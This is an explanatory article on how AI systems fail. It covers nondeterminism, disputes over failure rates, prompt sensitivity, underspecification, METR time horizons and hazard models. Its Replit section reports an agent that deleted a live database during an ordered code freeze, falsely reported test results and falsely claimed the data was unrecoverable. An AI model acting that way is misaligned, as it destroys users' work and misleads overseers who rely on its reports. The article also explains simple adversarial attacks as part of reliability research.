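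An AI system's output for the same request can vary because of other people's requests. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a *batch*. The software splits up its long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. A busy server therefore calculates slightly different scores from a quiet one, and if two tokens have almost equal scores, the difference can change which one ranks higher. The same set of requests would produce the same outputs, so the variation isn't random from the operator's point of view, but it looks random to a user who can't see the other requests.

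Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Both birthplaces are correct, so this difference was not a failure.

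One changed token can alter everything after it in a language model's answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most diverged almost immediately.

### What it costs to remove the variation

The early fixes slowed text generation. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a batch of work that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's version and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang processed all 11 in the slower way, and output fell by 56%. They proposed generating text at full speed, rechecking it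 in short stretches with a fixed order of addition, and redoing any stretch that differed.

Repeatable modes have since become faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that many fast routines are already unaffected by batch size, and that results vary when the server switches between routines. Their software fixes the choice of routine in advance. Responses took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. However, settings chosen for one kind of traffic can be slow for another, in the worst case taking more than four times as long as settings chosen for that traffic. According to *Vosti* (2026), the developers of vLLM (another program for running models), SGLang and DeepSeek have all added repeatable modes to production software.

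These modes don't guarantee the same answer on every setup. In Xin and colleagues' work, outputs match only when the model, the hardware arrangement and the settings stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of GPUs can change the answers. The effect is greatest in models that write out long chains of reasoning, where a small rounding difference near the start can change the argument that follows.

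Removing the variation in a model's output doesn't remove its failures. Xin and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With normal software, the wording changed on 790 of the problems but the final answer changed on only 33, or 2.5%, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. In SGLang's repeatable mode, accuracy was 93.6% and the wording never changed with the load, so the model got the same problems wrong each time, about 84 of them.

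On this test, server load accounted for few of the errors. The share could well be larger for agents, because a changed token early in a task may lead to a different action. Rabanser and colleagues measure agents' consistency separately.

### Do failure rates apply to AI at all?

Khlaaf objects to using hardware reliability methods on AI systems. These methods start with parts that have clear functions and measured failure rates. She argues that software fails because of its design, so trying to measure its safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems. Analyzing parts individually can also miss failures caused by their interactions.

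Khlaaf describes how safety standards handle conventional software. Engineers first decide how much a safety function has to reduce a risk, then assign the function a *safety integrity level*, which corresponds to a target probability of failure on demand. Hardware engineers can compare measured failure rates with the target, while software developers follow stricter methods of design, checking and testing as the level rises. Relying on stricter development methods is much weaker for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Khlaaf notes that many of the usual techniques, such as formal proofs about code, don't transfer to learned models. She also doubts that anyone can quantify AI failures as engineers do for industrial control equipment, because AI failures are too novel and too variable.

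Researchers in the software reliability tradition reply that a failure rate requires only that demands arrive unpredictably, not that anything physical wears out. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that standards already use the probability of failure on demand for systems such as nuclear plant protection, and that researchers have studied this measure extensively.

Zhao lists the conditions under which the share of failed tests is a fair estimate of the probability of failure. The tests must be independent draws from a stable operational profile, the system must stay the same and reset between tests, and whoever judges the results must recognise failures accurately. Otherwise, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, 2,000 test conversations that all rely on the same few retrieved documents may contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. An update to the model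 can also make earlier results irrelevant. Zhao presents his approach to language models as a research programme and says that nobody has yet validated it as a whole.

Khlaaf is right that a failure rate is a poor tool for finding faults. The second user in the earlier example can't learn from a rate of 2.1% that 96% of the failures come from unusual requests. It would also be a mistake to give a language model a mean time between failures, as if it were a pump, because age alone doesn't change its parameters. But one can still count how often a fixed system fails in a particular use. Khlaaf herself, in her example risk assessment, rates biased output from a language model as "occasional", meaning a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. She accepts that frequency matters, and the disagreement is about whether anyone can measure it well enough.

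How well developers can predict the requests a system will receive depends heavily on the product. A company that uses a language model only to answer billing questions can check its records to see what customers ask and how often. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose assistant before its release. Khlaaf proposes that developers define an *operational design domain*, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system should work properly, and assess the risks of each application separately. Zhao proposes a similar description that also includes how often each kind of request occurs. Without such a description, a single failure rate for a general-purpose model has no clear meaning.

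Agents are harder still because an agent's earlier actions change the conditions for its later ones, and the tools it uses can change while the model stays the same. Zhao leaves a full method for agents to future research.

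## Why do AI failures come with so little warning?

An operator can use a failure rate to estimate roughly how many failures to expect, but not to predict when the next one will come. Measuring a tyre's tread depth helps the operator judge when it is nearing failure. A learned system with fixed parameters has no comparable measure of wear, because answering a request doesn't change the parameters, though the world around the system may change.

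A run of successes is therefore evidence of how often the system fails, but not of how close it is to failing. In the earlier plate example, a 10 mm crack meant that the plate had about 147,000 load cycles left. Nobody can examine a language model and work out how many requests it will handle before it fails.

Stable results from repeated runs can hide a model's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had language models pick the 20 most important genes from the same experimental data. Repeating either of two similar prompts gave very stable lists, but for some models, the lists from the two prompts had few genes in common. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been reasonable. Still, a researcher who repeated only one of the prompts would have seen no sign that the other gave different results.

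### Failing inputs can lie very close to successful ones

A bridge that safely carries 10 tonnes will almost certainly carry 10.01. Engineers rely on this when they test a few loads and assume that the ones in between are safe. Developers of learned systems have to make a similar assumption about inputs between their training examples, but that assumption is much less reliable.

The clearest evidence that AI systems can fail with little warning comes from adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a small change to an input to make the model give a wrong answer. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) lists these attacks as a critical issue for reliability.

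Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "dog" and a negative total means "bear". Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a particular photograph of a dog has a total of 100. If an attacker changes every pixel by 2, always in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 200, to −100. The classifier now answers "bear", although the photograph looks the same to a person. If each pixel instead goes up or down by 2 at random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by only about 2.

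This is how a system can succeed on thousands of inputs even though each one is close to an input that would make it fail. Ordinary variation almost never pushes all the pixels in the harmful direction, but an attacker can work out that direction. Real networks are more complicated than this classifier, but they also add up many small contributions.

Models that seem identical can also be vulnerable to different shifts in their inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) analysed a simplified neural network mathematically. They found a small shift that roughly tripled one network's error but barely affected another that differed only in its random starting weights.

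Ordinary users can change a model's performance just by rewording a request. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, describe a user whose model fails at "Add 3913 and 92" and then gets "3913 + 92 =" right. In medicine, *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites a study by Hager and colleagues in which phrasing changed the performance of clinical language models by 8–50% and the order of information changed it by 5–18%.

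*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) looks for the cause inside the models. Image classifiers tend to group pictures of the same kind together in their internal representations. The paper reports that language models don't group prompts with the same meaning in this way. If a model's representations of two such prompts stay far apart, its answers may differ.

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from poor marking, however. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that many tests use rigid rules that reject correct answers in unexpected wording, such as "the second option" instead of "B". When a language model judged the answers instead, the variation between prompts fell substantially. Newer models may also be steadier. In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a set of planning problems in Bangla, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 87.0% on problems in formal language and 82.5% on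 problems that mixed languages. But similar average scores can hide many changes in individual answers.

### Accidental cues

A model can pass its tests for the wrong reason. D'Amour and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink was a useful clue as long as the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, but it would be no help in a clinic that photographs lesions before a doctor has marked them.

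In that case the training data favoured the wrong cue. D'Amour and colleagues focus more on a different problem, *underspecification*, in which several models fit the data equally well, so the data do not determine which one training produces.

They illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate of $\beta$ per day and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

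$$\beta - \frac{1}{D},$$

and early data reveal only this difference. To take made-up numbers, $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ gives growth of 0.1 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$. Both versions fit the early data perfectly. But the first predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 1.5%. Checking them against more early data would not help, because they agree there.

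The same thing happens in large learned systems. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not clearly predict its score on the pixelated one.

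Researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. If a hospital bought one of these copies and then installed a new type of camera, it would be relying partly on luck, and it could not use the standard test results to find out whether it had a good copy.

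Language models pick up accidental cues too, such as the familiar wording of a puzzle. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested models on well-known puzzles and on versions altered to make them trivial. An altered river-crossing puzzle might provide a boat big enough for everyone. The models did very well on the originals but tended to fail the trivial versions, in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals.

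Current models with similar standing can also have quite different weaknesses. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of about 100 programming tasks, the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks. Claude was ahead on eight of these and GPT on six. The models were trained differently, so this isn't underspecification in the strict sense. But a customer who compares only their overall scores has the same problem as the hospital.

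### Wrong answers look like right ones

An AI system's wrong output can look the same as a correct one. When the bear detector mistakes a dog for a bear, it outputs "bear", exactly as it would for a real bear. A seized pump is easier to notice because the water stops. Conventional software can also fail silently, as the billing program did when it sent out a wrong bill, but a language model is especially likely to fail this way because it produces fluent text whether or not the content is true.

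Pan and colleagues mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court. They also mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A reader couldn't have detected either error from the form of the text, and would have had to look up the references or the airline's policy.

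A confidence score could help warn users of failures if it were accurate. Without an accurate score, they have to judge for themselves which tasks are easy enough to trust to a model.

### Can users stay safe by sticking to easy tasks?

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues tested this on 32 language models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about the locations of cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting data. They worded each question 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers, with the temperature set to zero. They also used surveys to rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to get it wrong.

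Models were less accurate on questions that people found harder, so human judgement of difficulty was useful. But the models made errors at almost every level of difficulty. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

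The researchers also separated wrong answers from cases where the model avoided answering. Early models often gave responses that didn't answer the question, which at least made the failure obvious. Later models, trained to follow instructions, did this much less, but plausible wrong answers replaced many of those responses. Avoidance also didn't reliably increase on harder questions, where it would have been most useful.

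In a second survey, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. Zhou and colleagues looked for a range of questions where models rarely erred and people rarely missed the errors. They found such a range only among easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check.

The study's newest models date from 2023, and it excludes models that reason at length or use tools. Most of the people surveyed were not experts, and nobody knew how often real users phrase questions in each of the 15 ways.

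Newer models do have ranges where they rarely fail. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested five recent models on 80 programming problems at four levels of difficulty. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, which are common languages. But the best score on the same problems in Befunge-98, an obscure language, was 11.2%. A programmer would expect some drop, but probably not one of 89 points. A perfect score on 80 problems also can't rule out a failure rate of a few percent.

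In *BANGLAPLAN*, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy was 96.0% on easy planning problems and 69.0% on hard ones, so difficulty for humans again helped predict failure, though the model still got some easy problems wrong. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was tested on flagging unsolvable problems and scored 100% on the easy ones and 99% on the hard ones. That is encouraging compared with the older models' failure to hold back answers, but recognising that a problem has no solution is different from recognising that it is too hard for the model.

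Some tasks that people find easy remain very hard for AI systems. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) asked people and models to do visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. These tests don't measure how often models fail at ordinary requests, but they show that people still can't safely predict how a model will do on an unfamiliar kind of task from how easy they find it themselves.

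### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He described what he wanted, and the agent wrote the code.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin built a prototype in a few hours and, on the seventh day, called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used". For the eighth day, Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* lists unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data, and The Register adds that the agent gave false reports about tests. Lemkin still seemed positive about Replit at the end of that day.

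On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. He had ordered a freeze on changes, and SaaStr says that his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then told him that he could not get the data back, but he recovered it. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* notes that the application was a demonstration, though it contained real data, and that he lost about 100 hours of work to the incident.

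SaaStr reports that the agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked". That reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model generates an explanation of its actions in the same way as any other text, and this agent had already given him false information about recovering the data.

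The events of the eighth day gave Lemkin good reason to doubt that the agent would follow instructions or report its work honestly, but they didn't indicate that a deletion was coming, let alone the next day.

The most useful warning was in the design of the service. Replit used one database for both development and live data, so a mistaken command during development could destroy real records. Users could have known this. In an undated thread on Replit's forum, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a newcomer asks how to protect live data during updates, and the reply says Replit doesn't directly allow separate databases. The hazard existed from the first day of Lemkin's project, and a week of good results didn't reduce it. The Stack also notes that Replit's documentation already said its restore feature covered databases, so Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim.

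Replit responded mainly by changing the system around the agent. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and offer a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything (Fortune, 2025).

### Are the instruments simply missing?

Cracks in metal are often invisible to the naked eye too. Anyone without inspection equipment would have thought Flight 232's engine disk broke without warning. Perhaps AI failures seem sudden only because nobody has yet built instruments that can detect the warning signs.

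*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models made few errors, concentrated in questions about probability and about science that is still changing. A doctor who knew this could be more careful with such questions. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) looks for signs of failure in the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

Disagreement between models might also warn of failure. When D'Amour and colleagues compared pairs of their 50 image classifiers, the two disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs of certain objects. They disagreed on 50.9% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings, where the classifiers were far less accurate. But in the genetics study, models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

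The lack of warning isn't a permanent feature of AI, but instruments for predicting a language model's failures would have to work differently from those used to inspect metal parts. A crack stays in the metal between inspections and grows at a rate that engineers can estimate, so they can use one measurement to decide when to replace a part. A fault in a model whose weights are fixed is there from the start and doesn't grow. Whether it causes a failure depends on the next request, so an instrument has to examine each request, or the model's processing of it, and give a warning before the answer takes effect.

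This is easy to measure for the simple dog-and-bear classifier. Changing every pixel by 1 in the harmful direction would bring the photograph's total from 100 to 0, so the photograph is one brightness level away from a different answer. For a language model, there is no accepted measure of how far apart two wordings are, so it is hard even to define how close a request is to failing.

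## Does the chance of failure grow with time?

A model with fixed parameters doesn't wear out, but its chance of failing can still change with time. An agent may fail more often on longer tasks, a chatbot may become less reliable as a conversation goes on, and a deployed model may get worse over months or years as the world changes. These effects have different causes, so a result about one may not hold for the others.

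### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, they fitted a curve relating the chance of success on a task to the time people needed for it. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

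METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could divide them up.

### Do agents have a half-life?

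Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard $\lambda$ for every minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then the familiar

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The 50% horizon, $T_{50}$, is the length at which this equals 0.5, so $T_{50} = -\ln(0.5)/\lambda$. Similarly, $T_{80} = -\ln(0.8)/\lambda$. Dividing one by the other removes $\lambda$:

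$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} = 0.322.$$

Every agent's 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of its 50% horizon, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stages has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of completing all three.

The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them can ruin the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

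The early data fitted a constant hazard fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. People did not fit the model, as they completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4%, which makes the difference even larger.

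Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fits the theory much less well than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

A Weibull curve can pass through both points. Its ratio of horizons is $0.322^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the shape, so

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 0.322}{\ln(27/289)} \approx 0.48.$$

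Taken literally, a shape parameter below 1 means that this agent is most likely to fail early in a task and becomes less likely to fail as it progresses.

Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameters clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people. Newer agents had lower hazards than older ones but much the same shape parameters.

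The choice of curve matters most for users who need high reliability. For Opus 4.5, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while the Weibull curve through the same two points implies about 2.5 seconds. Both figures are doubtful, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

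The shape of 0.48 is also sensitive to how tasks are selected and weighted. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the original data using only tasks that each model had attempted at least twice, and weighted them differently from METR. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 132 minutes, and the fitted curve implies an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes. The same two-point calculation would give a shape of 0.81, much closer to a constant hazard.

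### Unequal tasks can look like a falling hazard

Even a precise estimate of a shape below 1 wouldn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because METR's curve compares different tasks. Some of those tasks are harder than others that take people just as long.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but tasks come in two kinds, equally common at every length. Its half-life is 15 minutes on the hard kind and 8 hours on the easy kind. The success rates are as follows.

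| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| 30 minutes | 25% | 96% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 92% | 49% |
| 2 hours | 0.4% | 84% | 42% |

The overall success rate falls quickly at first, while the agent is losing the hard tasks, and then slowly, because nearly all its remaining successes are on easy ones. The 50% horizon is about 55 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 10.5 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. A Weibull curve through those two points has a shape parameter of 0.68, which looks like a falling hazard even though the hazard never falls on any individual task. Ord warned in a footnote to a 2025 paper that pooling tasks could have this effect.

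METR's results show that its tasks differ in how likely an agent is to succeed. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR plans six runs per task. If every run had a 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks, rather than the observed two-thirds.

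Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises steadily outside that range. This flat stretch comes from which tasks METR collected, not from what happens during a run, but it could make the hazard seem to fall.

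### What repeated runs can show

Ruiqi Zhao proves that a curve like METR's cannot rule out a rising hazard within tasks, however much data it is based on. But repeated runs of the same task provide more information.

If a task of length $t$ has a constant hazard $\lambda$, one run succeeds with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and two independent runs both succeed with probability $e^{-2\lambda t}$. A single run of a task with the same hazard but twice the length also succeeds with probability $e^{-2\lambda t}$. The two probabilities remain equal when easy and hard tasks are pooled, provided that the mix is the same at every length. In the example above, the chance that two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed is the average of 0.25² and 0.96², or 49%, which is also the success rate for single runs of one-hour tasks.

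For a Weibull hazard with shape parameter $\beta$, the chance that two independent runs of length $t$ both succeed equals the chance that one run of length $2^{1/\beta}t$ succeeds. This length is more than $2t$ if the hazard falls during a task and less than $2t$ if it rises.

Ruiqi Zhao applied this test to METR's public data. For Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, the matching length was about 1.35 times $t$, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 1.7. That corresponds to a shape of 2.3, which means a steeply rising hazard. The two-point fit had given a shape of 0.48. The other four leading models in that dataset also had intervals below 2. No model in either of METR's datasets had an interval entirely above 2, so the test gave no evidence of a falling hazard.

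The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. In METR's newer dataset, three of the five leading models that could be tested with runs from separate batches had intervals below 2. When the analysis used all pairs of runs but only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten leading models had an interval below 2. Runs may also agree for an unrelated reason, such as a shared fault in the test equipment, which would make the hazard seem to rise. Ruiqi Zhao is the paper's sole author and reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting, so the result needs independent checking.

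Even if the result holds, it could mean either that mistakes compound during a run or that tasks taking people twice as long are more than twice as hard for an agent. In the extreme case where an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, the matching length is exactly $t$ and the estimated shape is infinite, even if nothing about the agent changes as it works.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to stop the same task at several lengths or score every step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues scored every step and found that language models became more likely to err when their input contained their own earlier mistakes. The chance of error therefore did change within a run, although the task was deliberately simple. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a statistical model suited to such work, in which each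 of up to 20 steps has its own baseline risk.

### How firm are METR's figures?

METR's estimates have become less precise as agents have improved, because few tasks are hard enough for the best agents to fail. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

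In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks, which narrowed the interval somewhat. For Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models were still weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

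Horizons may also be shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. The 80% horizon on those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A company therefore can't use a horizon from METR's chart to decide how long a job it can safely give an agent.

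### The length of a conversation

Conversations are easier to study than tasks in one respect, because researchers can check the answer after every turn. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) tested nine language models this way, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 700 questions from 39 subjects and kept the conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. They then challenged that answer in up to eight follow-up messages, using tactics such as asking "Are you sure?", insulting the model, claiming expert knowledge or suggesting a wrong answer.

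A conversation failed at the first turn where the model gave an incorrect answer. In total, the data covered 36,951 turns. If $h(u)$ is the risk of failing at turn $u$, given no failure so far, the chance of getting through $t$ turns is

$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(u)\bigr).$$

The researchers tested their statistical models on 140 held-out conversations, 88 of which failed within eight turns. A constant risk of about 12% per turn would produce that many failures, but the average failure would then come at turn 3.9. The actual average was 5.7, so the risk must have risen as the conversations went on. Mixing easy and hard conversations can't explain the rise, because it makes the risk seem to fall over time. Later messages may have been harsher than earlier ones, though, in which case some of the rise came from that harshness rather than the length of the conversation.

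Li and colleagues also measured how much the meaning of the user's messages changed from one turn to the next. An abrupt change was associated with a much higher risk of failure, but a large total change over the conversation appeared to protect the model, multiplying the expected time to failure by 1.4 to 2.6.

The second finding is doubtful. Total change can only grow while a conversation continues, so a conversation that survives eight turns has had more time to accumulate change than one that fails at the second. Survival may therefore cause the large total, rather than the other way around. A protective effect is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most total change. That group lasted a median of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group.

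The researchers then used their model as an alarm. It gave a warning in 76% of the conversations that failed, a median of two turns before the failure, and a false alarm in 19% of the others. A simpler alarm based only on changes in the user's messages gave a warning in 62% of the failing conversations and a false alarm in 32% of the others.

These results come from conversations designed to make models fail. If only 2% of ordinary conversations failed and the alarm performed equally well, about 1 alert in 13 would be correct. The researchers ran the alarm on past conversations and did not test whether a warning would have helped anyone.

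A conversation accumulates text rather than physical wear. Because the model's parameters stay the same, a user can remove all of that text by starting a new conversation, which is easier than restoring a cracked engine disk.

### The age of a deployed model

The world changes while a deployed model's parameters stay fixed, and this can affect both parts of the formula for the probability of failure on demand:

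$$\mathrm{PFD}(t) = \sum_x P_t(x)\,O_t(x).$$

The frequencies $P_t(x)$ change when people start sending different requests, and the outcomes $O_t(x)$ change when the correct answers change. For example, as soon as an airline revises its bereavement fares, a chatbot trained on the old policy starts to fail on questions about them.

Suppose 5% of the questions people ask an assistant concern facts that each have a 20% chance of changing in any year, such as who runs a company. After one year, the assistant gets an extra 1% of all questions wrong. After three years, 49% of those facts have changed, and the assistant gets an extra 2.4% wrong. A search tool could prevent most of these errors, though the assistant would then depend on the search results.

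The best-known study of this decline is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, which Vela and colleagues published in 2022. They trained four standard types of model on data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, and tested them on later data. Performance got worse with age in 91% of cases. Some models declined gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then deteriorated abruptly.

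The study is good evidence that a fixed model can go out of date, but it can't be used to estimate the service life of a different system. The 91% figure is the share of model and dataset combinations that declined, not the share of all AI systems. The researchers chose those combinations from fields where conditions are always changing, and the models were much simpler than today's language models. The figure also doesn't show how large the declines were.

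Modern systems can also go out of date when the parts around the model change. Pan and colleagues note that a change in a tool's data format or in the documents a system retrieves can undermine an otherwise capable model. They argue that test results stop being valid when the model, its documents or its tools change, and that engineers should document each change and retest whatever it affects. On this view, whether a test result is still valid depends on what has changed since the test rather than on the result's age.

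This kind of ageing differs from wear in ways that affect maintenance. A model goes out of date even if nobody uses it, whereas tyres wear through use. As with other systematic failures, installing a fresh copy doesn't help. All the copies go out of date at the same time, so an operator can't stagger replacements as an airline does.

Unlike a crack in a disk, the decline can reverse. A model trained on summer data to forecast electricity demand may do badly in winter and recover the following summer. Operators can use drift detection to look for changes in a model's inputs or results, but they can't assume that the next change will be as gradual as the last.

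Some systems do change with use, because they learn from experience and keep the changes to their parameters. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each such change as a repair that creates a new version, and retesting the system. Unlike tread loss, these changes may make the system better or worse, so the number of requests it has handled does not measure damage.

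## Do more capable systems fail less erratically?

Newer AI models usually succeed more often than older ones, but their failures could be just as hard to predict. Suppose two systems each average an 80% success rate on the same ten tasks. The *variable* system has an 80% chance of success on every task. The *fixed* system always succeeds on eight of the tasks and always fails on the other two.

If each task is run five times, the variable system has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of succeeding on all five runs of a given task. For the fixed system, that chance averages 80% over the ten tasks. Researchers call this measure pass^k, where k is the number of runs. A more lenient measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds. With five runs, it is 99.97% for the variable system and still 80% for the fixed one.

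Which system is better depends on whether anyone can check the results. A programmer with good tests can rerun the variable system after a failure, and two attempts are enough 96% of the time. Rerunning the fixed system never helps. Without a check, the fixed system is easier to use, as the opening section explained, but only for tasks that someone has already tried. If a user picks one of the ten tasks at random and knows nothing about it, both systems have a 20% chance of failing.

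Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with an *outcome-consistency* score, $C_{\text{out}}$. If a share $p$ of an agent's runs on a task succeed, the agent scores $(2p-1)^2$ on that task, and $C_{\text{out}}$ is the average over all tasks. Over many runs, the variable system scores 0.36 and the fixed system scores 1, as would a system that always fails.

Scores based on only a few runs are too high, because a few runs often agree by chance. A system that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task it scores 0.2 on average.

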